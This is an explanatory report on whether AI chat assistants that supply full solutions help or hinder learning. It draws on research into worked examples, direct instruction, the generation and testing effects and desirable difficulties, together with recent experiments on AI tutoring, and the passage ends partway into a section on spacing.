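# AI tutors that hand over answers: what research on direct instruction, the illusion of progress and learned helplessness predicts

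## The question and the ideas it rests on

General chat assistants such as ChatGPT will solve almost any school exercise and show the working. Educational psychologists were studying how ready-made solutions affect learners decades before these assistants existed, and their answers seem to contradict each other.

Suppose an adult relearning fractions asks an AI assistant for (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Within seconds, the assistant rewrites 1/2 as 4/8, subtracts to get 3/8, multiplies the numerators and the denominators to get 15/48, and divides both by 3 to get 5/16. Every step is correct and short enough to follow. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of the problems set to several hundred adults, some of whom had the AI model GPT-5 open in a sidebar.

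Suppose the learner then has to solve a new problem of the same kind, (5/6 − 1/4) × 3/5, without the assistant. One prediction is that the earlier solution will help, because it showed the learner a correct method from start to finish. Someone left alone with the first problem might have subtracted the numerators and denominators separately, got 6/6, and practised a mistake. The opposite prediction is that the solution will hurt, because the assistant did the work the learner needed to do: seeing that the subtraction comes first, finding a common denominator, and remembering that multiplication does not need one. Experiments support both predictions.

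### Performance and learning

People agree that the assistant helps with the first problem but disagree about whether it helps with the next one. Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does during practice with any help present, from learning, which is what they can still do later without it. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, a review of several decades of experiments, tie learning to long-term retention and transfer. Pan and Bjork (2020) define retention as keeping knowledge or a skill over weeks, months and years. Transfer means applying it in situations that differ from the ones in which a person trained. Our adult has retained the skill of subtracting fractions if they can still do it next spring, and has transferred it if they can also work out how much of a tin of paint is left.

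When students can use an AI assistant, a practice score is a poor measure of learning, because a student who copies twelve answers gets the same score as one who works them out. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse on an exam without it.

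A practice score can mislead even when nobody has had any help. Soderstrom and Bjork describe an experiment by Rohrer and Taylor, who taught people to find the volumes of four unusual solids. One group did four problems on each solid before moving to the next, and the other did the same kinds of problems in mixed order. The first group got more of the practice problems right. *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) reports that on new problems a week later, the first group scored 20% and the mixed group scored 63%. A likely reason is that someone who has just used a formula three times doesn't have to decide which formula the fourth problem needs, but has to on the test.

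Learning can also occur without showing in performance. In an experiment by Tolman and Honzik, rats wandered a maze for ten days with no food at the end and made about as many errors as rats that never found food there. When food appeared on day eleven, their errors dropped almost at once to the level of rats that had found food there all along, because they had already learned the maze.

This affects how much weight to give the many studies that report large benefits from AI in education. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) single out a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 69 studies to measure the effect of ChatGPT and similar tools on "student learning". It reported a large gain in "academic performance" instead, which they think probably reflects success on the immediate task. They want researchers to use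 retention and transfer tests.

### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence on ready answers comes from one kind of experiment. Researchers divide people into groups at random and let one group practise with some kind of help and the other with different help or none. Then everyone takes the same test without AI or other help. This report uses that unassisted test as its measure of learning. People who choose to use an assistant may be weaker at the subject, busier or keener than people who don't. With enough people, random division spreads such differences about evenly, so a gap in test scores can be attributed to the practice. Some researchers give a second unassisted test a week or more later.

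In the fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues recruited 354 adults in the United States through an online platform and gave them twelve fraction problems. The AI group could use GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and both groups did three more problems alone. In both groups, anyone who submitted a wrong answer saw the correct solution. The experiment therefore compared getting solutions on request with getting them only after a mistake, which is a narrower question than whether seeing solutions helps people learn.

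Randomly assigned groups can also stop being comparable if people are dropped later. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, to ensure that everyone left could handle basic fractions. But people in the AI group could pass that filter using the assistant's answers. The AI group lost 6 of its 191 members and the control group lost 43 of its 163, so the groups in the final comparison were probably no longer alike, and the AI group may have kept weaker people. Liu and colleagues ran the experiment again with 667 people, this time filtering on a short test before practice began. They also gave the control group a sidebar with solutions to problems already done, and removed it when the AI group lost the assistant, in case the sudden change of screen was itself upsetting people. The gap between the groups was smaller in this second experiment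 but did not disappear.

Liu and colleagues did not run a delayed test. Their sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, and they write that they cannot tell whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Students take an immediate unassisted test while the material is still fresh, and Rohrer and Taylor's experiment with solids shows that the ranking of practice methods can change within a week. Too few AI studies include delayed tests, but in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had access to AI did better on unassisted tests both immediately and a week later.

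### Reading an effect size

Experimenters usually report the gap between two groups as an effect size. This is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose two groups sit a 20-mark test without help. People who practised alone average 12 marks, people who practised with an assistant average 10, and the SD is 4. The effect size of the assistant is then (10 − 12) / 4 = −0.5 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the assistant group did worse than about 69% of the people who practised alone. Dividing by the SD shows how large the gap is relative to the spread of scores. A two-mark gap is small on a test where scores run from 0 to 20, but very large on one where nearly everybody gets 11, 12 or 13.

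Whether an effect size of 0.5 is large depends on the comparison. The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested in the 1960s that 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and people still quote those figures. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, objects that Cohen based them on a handful of tightly controlled laboratory studies, mostly of undergraduates. Across 747 randomised trials of education programmes that used standardised tests, Kraft found a median effect of 0.10 SD, and proposes counting 0.20 SD or more as large for such trials. Many programmes have almost no effect. Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, reports that 36% of the effects in such trials are below 0.05 SD.

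Judged against these lower figures, though, the effects in experiments on AI help would look misleadingly large. Kraft also reports that tests researchers design around their own material often give effects two to four times as large as broad state tests do, and that tests given straight after a programme tend to give larger effects than later ones. Liu and colleagues' tests have both features, since they consist of three fraction problems given minutes after a dozen similar ones. The AI group finished 0.45 SD behind in the first experiment and 0.20 SD behind in the repeat. These gaps do not show that a quarter of an hour with GPT-5 undoes a year of school, even though Kraft finds that a whole school year adds only about 0.40 SD or less by the age of ten or eleven.

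### Memory, schemas and novices

The case for showing people full solutions rests on a theory of how memory works. Working memory is the small amount a person can hold in mind and work on at once, and long-term memory is the store of everything they know and can do. *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (Kirschner, Sweller and Clark, 2006) defines learning as a change in long-term memory. When people solve a problem, they draw on long-term memory largely through schemas, which are organised patterns of knowledge that a person can each use as one unit.

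When working out (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, someone fluent in fractions does the subtraction by recalling "put both over 8" as a single step. Someone without that schema has to notice that the denominators differ, work out that 2 goes into 8 four times, and multiply the numerator of 1/2 by four, all while remembering that the result must be multiplied by 5/6. A novice is someone who has few schemas for the task at hand, whatever else they know, so an accountant can be a novice at chess.

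An adult relearning fractions isn't quite a beginner, because they probably learned the schema once and still have some of it. The same goes for the participants in Liu and colleagues' repeat experiment, which included only people who could already solve at least one of three simple fraction problems. This largely excluded complete beginners, for whom the case for full solutions is supposed to be strongest.

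### What an assistant hands over

Kirschner and colleagues use "direct instruction" to mean fully explaining the concepts and procedures students have to learn and supporting how they go about learning them, which is more than telling them the answer. In the lessons that *Putting Students on the Path to Learning* (Clark, Kirschner and Sweller, 2012) recommends, a teacher walks students through both the procedure and the ideas behind it before they try a problem on their own. More generally, the term covers teaching that explains and models each step, then guides practice and withdraws help as the learner improves. Direct Instruction, with capital letters, is the name of the scripted teaching programmes that Siegfried Engelmann developed.

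By comparison, the assistant's reply about 5/16 models the steps, so it can serve as a worked example, a problem shown with every step of its solution and meant to be studied. But it doesn't explain why 1/2 can be rewritten as 4/8. Nobody watches the learner attempt the next problem, and the help stays at full strength for as long as the learner keeps asking. A learner who asks only for the result gets "5/16" without the steps.

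An assistant could supply more of the missing parts if somebody set it up to do so. Researchers therefore distinguish an open chatbot, which is a general chat assistant that gives full answers on request, from a guarded tutor, which is an AI tutor instructed by its designers to give hints or ask questions before, or instead of, the full answer. The same underlying model can run either. Bastani and colleagues tested both, and *The Effortless Trap* (Brcic and Frljic, 2026) reports that the guarded version removed nearly all of the harm to exam scores.

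An illusion of progress is a learner's belief that they have learned more than an unassisted test shows. Learned helplessness is passivity after experiences in which nothing a person did affected the outcome, though many writers use the phrase loosely for giving up sooner after getting used to help. Liu and colleagues, who counted how often people skipped problems, use the more cautious term reduced persistence.

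### Where researchers stand

Kirschner, Sweller and Clark argue that novices learn from full solutions. They draw on cognitive load theory, in which searching for a method uses up a novice's working memory, and conclude that the novice would do better to study a method that works. Elizabeth and Robert Bjork, by contrast, represent the view that full solutions displace learning. They write in their 2011 chapter that a person who looks up something they could have produced themselves gives up "a powerful learning opportunity", because producing an answer strengthens memory for it in a way that reading does not (the generation effect).

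Much of the contradiction depends on whether learners "could have produced" the answer. Robert Bjork (2016), in *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning*, says that learners must have the prior knowledge and cues to succeed in producing it, and that the difficulty does them no good otherwise. Kirschner and colleagues make a matching exception, holding that the advantage of guidance recedes once learners know enough to guide themselves. Each camp has therefore already conceded part of the other's case, and the view that it all depends rests on these concessions.

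That view is easy to agree with but not much use until someone says what it depends on. It may depend on the material, what the learner already knows, and what the learner does with the answer. A chat assistant constrains the last of these least. One adult types "answer?" and copies 5/16 into the box. Another gets the same solution, reads the steps, covers them up and works the problem again from the start. I expect researchers in both camps would predict that the second adult will do better on a new problem such as (5/6 − 1/4) × 3/5.

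## Why full solutions can teach: worked examples and direct instruction

The adult who reads the assistant's steps, covers them up and works the problem again is doing roughly what John Sweller has recommended to beginners since the 1980s. Sweller, an Australian educational psychologist, developed cognitive load theory, and Paul Kirschner and Richard Clark joined him in defending its lessons for teaching. Alexander Renkl, a German psychologist, studies the same kind of solutions but pays more attention to what learners do with them. All four base their case on the burden that searching for a method puts on a beginner, and none of them thinks that people learn fractions by hearing that the answer is 5/16.

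### What searching costs a beginner

A school algebra exercise might be to solve a = ag + b for a. Someone who has solved many such equations sees that a appears twice, collects those terms to get a − ag = b, factorises to get a(1 − g) = b, and divides to get a = b/(1 − g). A beginner may start by subtracting b and dividing by g, which gives (a − b)/g = a and leaves a on both sides. The beginner now has to keep the goal in mind, see that this equation doesn't meet it, work out what went wrong, choose another move and remember which moves have already failed.

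That is too much to hold at once. Kirschner and colleagues cite estimates that working memory holds about seven new items, or perhaps only four, and they suspect that people can actively work on only two or three. Within about 30 seconds, people lose almost everything they don't rehearse. These limits apply only to new material, though. After a brief look at a position from a real game, strong chess players can rebuild it far better than beginners, but they lose that advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Their skill therefore comes from the many positions they have stored, not from better short-term memory.

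Searching for a method and learning it both draw on the same limited working memory. A search is aimed at finding the answer, which a person can do without storing anything in long-term memory. Our beginner may eventually stumble on factorising, write b/(1 − g) and be unable to say which step solved the problem. Kirschner and colleagues point to experiments in which people solved problems for long periods and learned almost nothing.

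A worked example spares the learner the search for a solution, so they can attend to how the steps connect. In this example, a appeared twice, so the solver had to collect the terms containing a before dividing. A learner who notices this has begun to form a schema that also works for p = pq + r.

Cognitive load theorists distinguish three kinds of demand on working memory. Intrinsic load comes from the material and depends on how many of its parts a learner has to hold in mind together. Extraneous load comes from the way the material is taught, and includes searching for a solution. Germane load is the effort that goes into building schemas. A good worked example should cut extraneous load and leave room for germane load. So for a beginner, half an hour of reading solutions can be better preparation for a test of problem solving than half an hour of solving problems.

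### The algebra experiments

In 1985 Sweller and Cooper published five experiments on this idea. The first compared Year 9, Year 11 and university mathematics students. Much like the chess players, the more experienced students remembered equations better, and they were better at telling apart equations that look alike but need different solutions.

In the other four experiments, some students studied worked examples paired with similar problems to solve, while others solved all the problems. Studying the examples took much less time than solving the problems, and the students who studied them later solved new problems of the same kind faster and with fewer mistakes. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on the paper, both groups studied for the same amount of time in the fifth experiment, and the examples group then took about half as long on similar test problems and made a fifth as many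 errors.

The worked examples taught a procedure quickly, but the benefit disappeared when the test problems had a different structure. A student who has studied a = ag + b may do well on p = pq + r but have no advantage on a = (b + ag)/c. Sweller and Cooper concluded that beginners' knowledge of algebra consists of a few narrow schemas, and that general rules may emerge only after a lot of practice on a wider range of problems.

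Researchers have repeated the comparison many times since. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 effects from 55 studies, reported in 43 articles. The average effect was g = 0.48, measured in standard deviations with a small correction for sample size. The University of Delaware, where Barbieri works, describes this as a gain of 18 percentile points. The studies cover primary school to university, though most concern algebra or geometry in the middle years of school, and most took place in classrooms.

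The gain was about the same whether students were practising a method or learning it for the first time. Seeing only correct solutions helped more than seeing deliberately wrong ones, either alone or with correct ones.

Kraft's warnings about short experiments and tests close to the taught material apply here. The comparison group matters even more, because most of these experiments compare worked examples with ordinary practice problems. When the comparison group solves its problems with a computer tutor that gives feedback and hints, the advantage in test scores can disappear. In those comparisons, people who studied examples learned about as much in less time, which is still useful for an adult with one free hour in the evening.

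There is less evidence on how long the gain lasts. Adeniji and Baker (2023) used worked examples to teach complex algebra to 72 pupils aged 14 and 15. Scores rose, but the pupils had lost part of the gain by the delayed test. Some forgetting follows any kind of teaching, so this loss isn't evidence against worked examples in particular.

### Solutions that teach badly

A correct solution can still be a poor example. The review *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry, Renkl et al., 2000) describes a geometry experiment by Tarmizi and Sweller in which students had to match a written solution to a separate diagram. The students who studied these examples did no better on the test than students who had solved the problems, and took longer over it. Looking back and forth had used up the mental capacity that the examples were supposed to free. When Tarmizi and Sweller wrote the steps into the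 diagram, studying examples worked better than solving problems. They named the problem with the separate format the split-attention effect. A learner who reads an assistant's proof on a phone while the figure is in a book has the same problem.

Layout also affects whether learners see the parts of a method. Catrambone found that people solved unfamiliar problems better when the example grouped its steps into labeled sub-goals, such as "collect the terms containing a". The wording of the label hardly mattered, and leaving a gap between groups worked as well. He thinks grouping leads people to ask themselves why those steps belong together.

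How much an example teaches also depends on what comes before and after it. Trafton and Reiser taught programming with six examples and six matching exercises. Students who did each exercise right after its example were faster and more accurate on new problems than students who read all six examples first. Reed and Bolstad found that a simple example and a complex one together taught more than either alone, even when the single example came with written instructions for the procedure. In other experiments, people who studied an example and then solved a problem scored higher than people who tried the problem first and then saw the example.

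### Reading a solution and explaining it

In 1989, Chi and colleagues showed that people study worked examples in different ways, contrary to what early experimenters had assumed. They listened to university students who were new to physics talk through examples. Those who later solved more problems had more often explained to themselves why a step followed and tied it to the underlying principle. They were also better at noticing when they hadn't understood something. Chi thought this habit, which psychologists call self-explanation, mattered because most written solutions leave out the reasons for some steps, and learners have to supply them.

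Chi's students chose how much to explain, so stronger students may simply have explained more. Renkl and colleagues addressed this objection by spending about fifteen minutes training half of their learners to explain the steps in examples about compound interest. The other half had a session on thinking aloud. The trained group explained about two standard deviations more and did better on problems that went beyond the examples. On the test problems closest to the examples, learners who knew little about the subject gained most from the training.

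Most people don't do this without training. In an earlier study, Renkl found that only a minority of students studied examples in a way that led to success. Some of this minority predicted the next step and checked it, while others worked out which principle each part relied on. The majority read quickly and moved on. Renkl's work therefore adds a condition to Sweller's theory. Removing the search frees working memory, but the learner may not use the freed capacity.

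Printing questions such as "why does this step follow?" next to a solution prompts students to explain it to themselves. Such prompts raised scores by 0.55 SD on average across 69 comparisons in many subjects. But Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples in mathematics helped less with such prompts than without them.

That result comes from comparing different studies, which may have differed in other ways, so it doesn't show that any particular prompt did harm. There are plausible reasons for it, though. Nathan and colleagues found that training in self-explanation helped students with algebra story problems but not with rearranging equations, where there is little to explain beyond the procedure. And a beginner who can't answer a prompt has to search for an answer, which is the kind of work the example was meant to remove. Stark avoided this by leaving blanks in the solution for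 learners to fill in, then telling them whether they were right. His learners explained more and transferred the method better than those who saw complete solutions, although Paas found no such difference in an earlier experiment.

### Direct instruction and Project Follow Through

In direct instruction, the teacher controls what the learner does with the solution. The teacher solves a = ag + b aloud, giving a reason for each step. The class then works through similar equations with the teacher, who asks many short questions to catch mistakes within seconds and correct them before pupils practise them. The teacher moves on when the pupils can do the work alone, and teaches the step again if they can't.

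The help then gradually decreases. In Renkl's version, the pupil first sees a complete solution. The next example stops at a(1 − g) = b, and the pupil does the division. The one after stops at a − ag = b, and finally the pupil gets only the equation. In Engelmann's scripted programmes, small groups of children at the same level answer aloud together on a signal, many times a minute.

The largest trial of these programmes was Project Follow Through, which the United States government began in the late 1960s to help children from poor families through their first years of school. Communities chose among competing teaching models, including Engelmann's and several that let children direct much of their own learning. The research firm Abt Associates compared the pupils with similar children outside the project and reported in 1977. Engelmann's pupils scored higher than those in the other models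 on tests of basic skills, reasoning and problem solving.

They also did best on the measures of self-esteem, even though one might expect children who are constantly shown what to do to feel less capable. One questionnaire was about how the children felt about themselves, and another was about whether they thought their successes and failures at school were their own doing. Models designed with self-confidence as a main aim did no better on either.

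Ernest House, Gene Glass and two colleagues objected to the evaluation in 1978. Communities had chosen their own models, so the groups may have differed from the start. The tests favored the models that drilled basic skills. Results for the same model also varied so much from town to town that House and his colleagues doubted the models could be ranked at all. These are serious objections to the ranking, but they aren't evidence that scripted teaching made children passive.

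In 2018, Stockard and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 328 studies of Direct Instruction, covering half a century and nearly 4,000 effects. The average gains in reading, mathematics, spelling and language were around half a standard deviation or more. Effects on self-esteem and attitudes were positive but not reliably different from zero. Many of the studies lacked random assignment, and Stockard directed research at an institute that promotes the programmes. Even if the figures are accurate, they measure the combined effect of demonstration, constant questioning, correction and placement by level, so we can't tell from them how much the demonstrations contributed.

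### The argument over guidance

In 2006, Kirschner, Sweller and Clark drew on this research to make a broader case against teaching with minimal guidance. They argued that discovery learning, problem-based learning, inquiry learning and similar approaches all expect students to find out essential things for themselves, and that half a century of evidence was against this idea. In an experiment by Klahr and Nigam, children who received direct instruction with examples learned far more science than children left to discover the same content. The few who did discover it were no better at applying it elsewhere than those who had been taught it.

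They also used evidence from medical schools. About 60 in North America had adopted problem-based courses, where small groups work out a patient's illness with a tutor who is told not to solve it for them. A 1993 survey found that these students did worse on basic science exams and studied longer each day. They got better marks for clinical work but ordered more unnecessary tests. Clark had also reviewed about 70 studies of how teaching methods suit different students, and found cases in which weaker students knew less after loosely guided teaching than before it.

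Cindy Hmelo-Silver and two colleagues replied in 2007 that Kirschner's group had misclassified well-guided methods. As Reed, Corbett and colleagues (2013) summarise their view, inquiry learning often works because it comes with scaffolding, temporary support that guides learners while they work. A tutor in a problem-based course suggests sources and alternatives, and a good inquiry lesson breaks the task into parts.

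Kirschner and colleagues describe a study by Aulls of teachers who set out to run discovery lessons. The most effective teachers stepped in when students got stuck, modelled procedures and showed students how to take notes. Kirschner's group concluded that discovery had failed and the teachers had rescued the lessons with instruction, but Hmelo-Silver could call the same teaching inquiry done properly.

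Both sides agree that beginners need help, but they disagree about whether that help should show the solution or support the learner in building one. The 2006 paper is of limited use in arguments about AI because most of its evidence compares strong guidance with very little. A guarded tutor that gives hints also guides the learner, so the failure of unguided discovery is no reason to prefer a pasted answer to a hint.

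### What a pasted answer leaves out

Cognitive load theory does make a prediction about AI assistants. A correct solution that shows its steps should help a novice who studies it and then solves a similar problem alone, compared with a novice who attempts both problems without help. An answer that someone copies from a chat window into a homework sheet usually lacks most of these conditions:

- It may have no steps, and then the learner has no moves to connect.
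- Nobody has studied it. Sweller and Cooper's students had nothing to do with an example except learn from it, but a student with a deadline can hand in a solution unread.
- No unaided problem follows it. The next exercise on the sheet may be an ideal partner for the example, but the assistant will solve that one too.
- The help doesn't fade.
- The learner may not be a novice.

Assistants now meet the one remaining condition, correctness, far better than they did a few years ago. Pardos and Bhandari (2024) had the December 2022 version of ChatGPT solve 75 textbook problems in algebra and statistics for *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, and 32% of its solutions were wrong. Current models rarely get such problems wrong.

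Pardos and Bhandari removed ChatGPT's wrong solutions and tested the rest on 274 adults recruited online. Everyone took a three-question test, did five practice problems and then retook the test. During practice, one group could open ChatGPT's worked solutions, another could open hints by human tutors, and the control group could only see whether they were right and ask for the bare answer, which they could paste in to move on. Scores rose by 17 percentage points with ChatGPT's solutions, by 12 with the human hints and by 2 in the control group. The difference between ChatGPT's solutions and the human hints could have been due to chance.

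The control group received answers without steps on request, so the experiment comes close to comparing solutions with and without steps. The steps seem to explain the ChatGPT group's larger gains. But that group started lower than the control group, at 44% against 55%, and finished only slightly higher, at 61% against 57%, partly because more of its members were assigned college algebra, the hardest of the four subjects. Within each subject, the ChatGPT group still gained more. The second test came minutes after the practice and repeated the questions from the first, so it measured neither transfer nor retention.

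A chatbot can also discuss a worked example, which should help people who don't explain the steps to themselves. Hahn, Falkenberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics*, tested whether this adds anything. The participants were 86 physics students at the University of Göttingen learning Gauss's law, which relates an electric field to the charge that produces it. The researchers randomly assigned nine existing tutorial groups to three kinds of material, three groups to each. Some students had a PDF with a complete solution for a hollow sphere and questions such as how to choose a suitable surface. Others had the same solution and similar questions from a chatbot, which discussed their replies and answered their own questions. The rest had only the lecture script. Everyone worked alone on the same problem during a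 90-minute session.

Average scores on a test of concepts rose from 58% to 74% with the chatbot, from 66% to 72% with the PDF and from 59% to 67% with the script. Neither the gains (p = .07) nor the final scores differed significantly between the groups. Students with the chatbot reported more of the productive kind of effort than students with the script, and found their material easier to use.

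The trial found no effect, but it was small enough that it could have missed a typical benefit from worked examples. With about 29 students per group, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about 0.75 SD or more, and the average benefit in Barbieri's meta-analysis is 0.48. Hahn and colleagues also had no record of how much anyone had used the chatbot. The students weren't complete beginners either, since they had already heard a lecture on Gauss's law and got more than half the marks before they started.

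On the same concept test four weeks later, students who had studied the PDF scored 81%, against 72% for the chatbot group and 65% for the script group. The gap between the PDF and script groups was large and statistically significant. But only 57 of the 86 students took the later test, and their groups had ranked in roughly the same order before the session, so Hahn and colleagues don't treat the gap as proof that learning from worked examples lasts longer.

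The students' later choices are easier to interpret. For a homework problem on Ampère's law, which plays a similar role for magnetic fields, they could use a new PDF example, a new chatbot version, both or neither. In each of the original groups, 62% to 71% used only the PDF, and at most 8% used only the chatbot. Nobody who had worked with the chatbot in the tutorial used only the chatbot for the homework. The students' biggest worry about AI was that it would weaken their ability to solve problems independently, but those who worried more were no less likely to use the chatbot.

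Hahn and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the students wanted to finish their homework, and that the PDF showed the whole solution at once while the chatbot kept asking them questions. An open chatbot is even quicker because it will solve the assigned problem itself without asking questions.

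## Why producing an answer can teach more than reading it: generation, retrieval and desirable difficulties

Robert and Elizabeth Bjork, memory researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, hold that recalling something, or working it out, strengthens memory for it more than seeing it again does. So do Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, who ran some of the best-known experiments on self-testing at Washington University in St. Louis. All four would probably say that the physics students who did their homework from the PDF without opening the chatbot lost something by missing its questions.

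The idea that recalling something teaches more than looking it up is older than the experiments that tested it. The psychologist William James, quoted in a review of research on testing by Roediger and Karpicke (2006), thought that if we recover forgotten words by an effort of memory, we will probably know them next time, but that if we look them up, "we shall very likely need the book once more".

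Robert Bjork's explanation starts from how memory differs from a recording. People store new information by linking it to what they already know, he writes, and they rebuild it from cues when they need it. Rebuilding it makes it easier to recall later and can make competing information harder to recall. If this holds for methods as well as facts, an adult who looks at 5/6 − 1/4 and recalls "common denominator" becomes more likely to think of it next time, and a little less tempted to subtract the numerators and denominators separately. Reading the assistant's line "rewrite both as twelfths" doesn't require any recall.

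### The generation effect

Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, tested the common belief that people remember what they produce better than what they are given. Some earlier experiments had let people make up their own words, and people may pick words they find easy to remember. So Slamecka and Graf made sure everyone ended up with the same words.

In their first experiment, the experimenter named a rule connecting two words. One group of students got cards showing the first word and only the first letter of the second. Given the rule "synonym", the word "rapid" and the letter "f", a student would say "fast". The reading group got cards with both words printed. Everyone said both words aloud once, so the groups differed only in whether "fast" came from the card or from the student. After 100 cards, the students had to pick the words they had met out of sets of three. Those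 who had produced the words recognised more of them and were more confident about the ones they got right.

The result held in four more experiments, whether the students had to recognise the words or recall them, and whether or not they knew a test was coming. These experiments were small, with 12 or 24 students each, and the gap wasn't always large. In the last one, students recalled 68% of the words they had produced and 61% of the words they had read.

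Another of the experiments, which may bear on hints, used rhyming pairs such as "save" and "cave". Producing "cave" made that word easier to remember but didn't help students recognise the cue word, "save". The result was less clear when Slamecka and Graf repeated the comparison with a recall test. If learning mathematics works in the same way, a student who fills in the last line of an assistant's solution will remember that line better, but not the lines the assistant wrote.

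That is very uncertain, because none of these students learned a new word. They already knew "fast", and the test only measured whether they remembered it from the experiment. Slamecka and Graf themselves suggested that producing the word might simply mean recalling it from general knowledge.

Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues (2007), in a meta-analysis also titled *The Generation Effect*, pooled 445 effects from 86 studies and found that people remembered what they had generated better than what they had read, by an average of 0.40 SD. In a later meta-analysis of 126 articles, people remembered about 10 percentage points more of what they had generated than of what they had read.

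The gain in the later analysis was 14 points when the same people generated some items and read others, but only 7 points when one group generated and another group read. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) had warned about this difference. People who do both may pay more attention to the items they generate, and recalling those items can interfere with recalling the rest. The AI experiments described so far compare separate groups, so 7 points is the better estimate of the gain to expect from them. Gains were also smaller in larger studies, possibly because small studies that found no gain went unpublished.

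The gain from generating an answer also depends on the material. Generating meaningless strings of letters produced no gain. Gardiner and Hampton (1985) found a gain for familiar compounds such as "cheesecake" but not for unfamiliar ones such as "cheese ketchup", and concluded that the item has to form a single unit for the person recalling it. A phrase like "common denominator" may not yet be a single unit for a beginner. Numbers gave an average gain of 21 points, which was larger than the gain for words. But Bjork, deWinstanley and Storm (2007) cite experiments by McNamara and Healy in which generating answers to arithmetic problems gave no advantage unless people used particular strategies for retrieving them.

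In experiments that compared easy and difficult ways of generating the same kind of item, the difficult ways did not produce larger gains (17 points, against 18 for the easy ways). On recall tests, though, people remembered more when they had started with fewer cues, for instance with a word and no first letter. The benefit doesn't seem to come from effort alone. How much of the answer the person produces may matter more.

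Most of this research used single words or pairs of words, but Schindler (2023) pooled experiments on learning from texts, including stories and explanatory writing. People who had to generate some of the content learned 0.41 standard deviations more than people who just read it, and extra time did not explain the gain.

### The testing effect

In a generation experiment, participants produce the answer from general knowledge. A student revising for an exam has to retrieve something they studied last week, and the gain in memory from doing so is the testing effect. Karpicke and Zaromb (2010) note that the generation and testing effects look very similar on the surface.

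Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had 120 undergraduates read two short passages for seven minutes each. The students then reread one passage for seven minutes and spent another seven writing down everything they could remember of the other, without being told what they had missed. Students who took a final test after five minutes recalled 81% of the passage they had reread and 75% of the one they had tested themselves on. But students who took it a week later recalled more of the self-tested passage (56%) than of the reread one (42%).

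In a second experiment, 180 students each worked on one passage for four periods in a row. Before leaving the first session, they rated how well they expected to remember the passage in a week, from 1 (not very well) to 7 (very well).

| After reading the passage once, students... | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after a week | Expected to remember (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| read it in three more periods | 83% | 40% | 4.8 |
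| read it in two more periods, then wrote down what they remembered | 78% | 56% | 4.2 |
| wrote down what they remembered, three times | 71% | 61% | 4.0 |

Students who only studied the passage read it about 14 times, while those who tested themselves three times read it three or four times. The study-only group expected to remember the most but remembered the least a week later.

This second experiment wasn't quite a fair comparison, because the students who tested themselves three times spent 35 minutes on the passage and those who only read it spent 20. In the first experiment, however, students spent seven minutes either rereading or testing themselves, and those who tested themselves still scored 14 points higher a week later.

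Rereading probably led to better recall after five minutes because it showed students the whole passage again, while students who wrote from memory reviewed only what they could recall, about 70% of the passage on these first tests. Seeing the passage after each attempt might have given the self-testers both advantages, and Roediger and Karpicke thought that feedback might improve their results further. They also point out that writing from memory was good practice for a final test that required it. On that reasoning, copying solutions is poor preparation for a mathematics exam, in which students have to produce solutions themselves.

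### Storage strength and retrieval strength

In 1992 the Bjorks proposed the New Theory of Disuse, which would explain why the better method can look worse at first. The name refers to an older idea that memories fade without practice. In the Bjorks' version, well-learned memories don't fade, but people lose access to them.

According to the theory, everything in memory has two strengths. Storage strength is how well someone has learned something, which depends on how closely it is connected to other things they know. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind given the current cues. Bjork and Bjork (2023), in *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction*, give everyday examples. The address of a house where you have lived for years is high in both. The address of a shop you first visited this morning may be easy to recall all day, but it has hardly any storage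 strength. The name of your best friend at primary school has high storage strength but low retrieval strength.

How well people do during practice depends entirely on retrieval strength, which is how easily they can recall something at that moment. If an adult solves a fraction problem right after reading a solution to a similar one, the method was easy to recall then, but it may have little storage strength, which is how well it has been learned.

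Psychologists had drawn similar distinctions before. Bjork and Bjork (2020) explain in *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice* that their contribution was to specify how the two strengths affect each other. The higher an item's storage strength, the more retrieval strength it gains from being studied or recalled again. But the higher its retrieval strength, the less storage strength it gains. When an item is as easy to recall as it can be, more practice adds little or nothing, so a little forgetting makes the next practice session more effective. The Bjorks also assume that recalling an item raises both strengths more than studying it again does.

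Suppose an adult reads the assistant's solution to (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 and immediately tries (5/6 − 1/4) × 3/5. The steps are still fresh, so solving the problem adds little storage strength. Two days later the same problem would take longer and the adult might get stuck on a step, but solving it would add more. An adult who asks for every answer doesn't practice recalling the method, which stays easy to follow because it is always on the screen. An hour of this could go smoothly and teach the adult little.

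The theory's weakness is that nobody can observe storage strength directly. Researchers infer it from how slowly people forget something or how quickly they relearn it. The theory predicts which of two ways of practising will produce longer-lasting learning, but not how much longer it will last or how many days a learner should wait before trying again.

### Spacing, interleaving and difficulties that don't help

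Robert Bjork coined the term desirable difficulty in 1994 for a condition that makes practice harder and slower but improves later unassisted performance. Producing an answer is one example, and spacing and interleaving are others.

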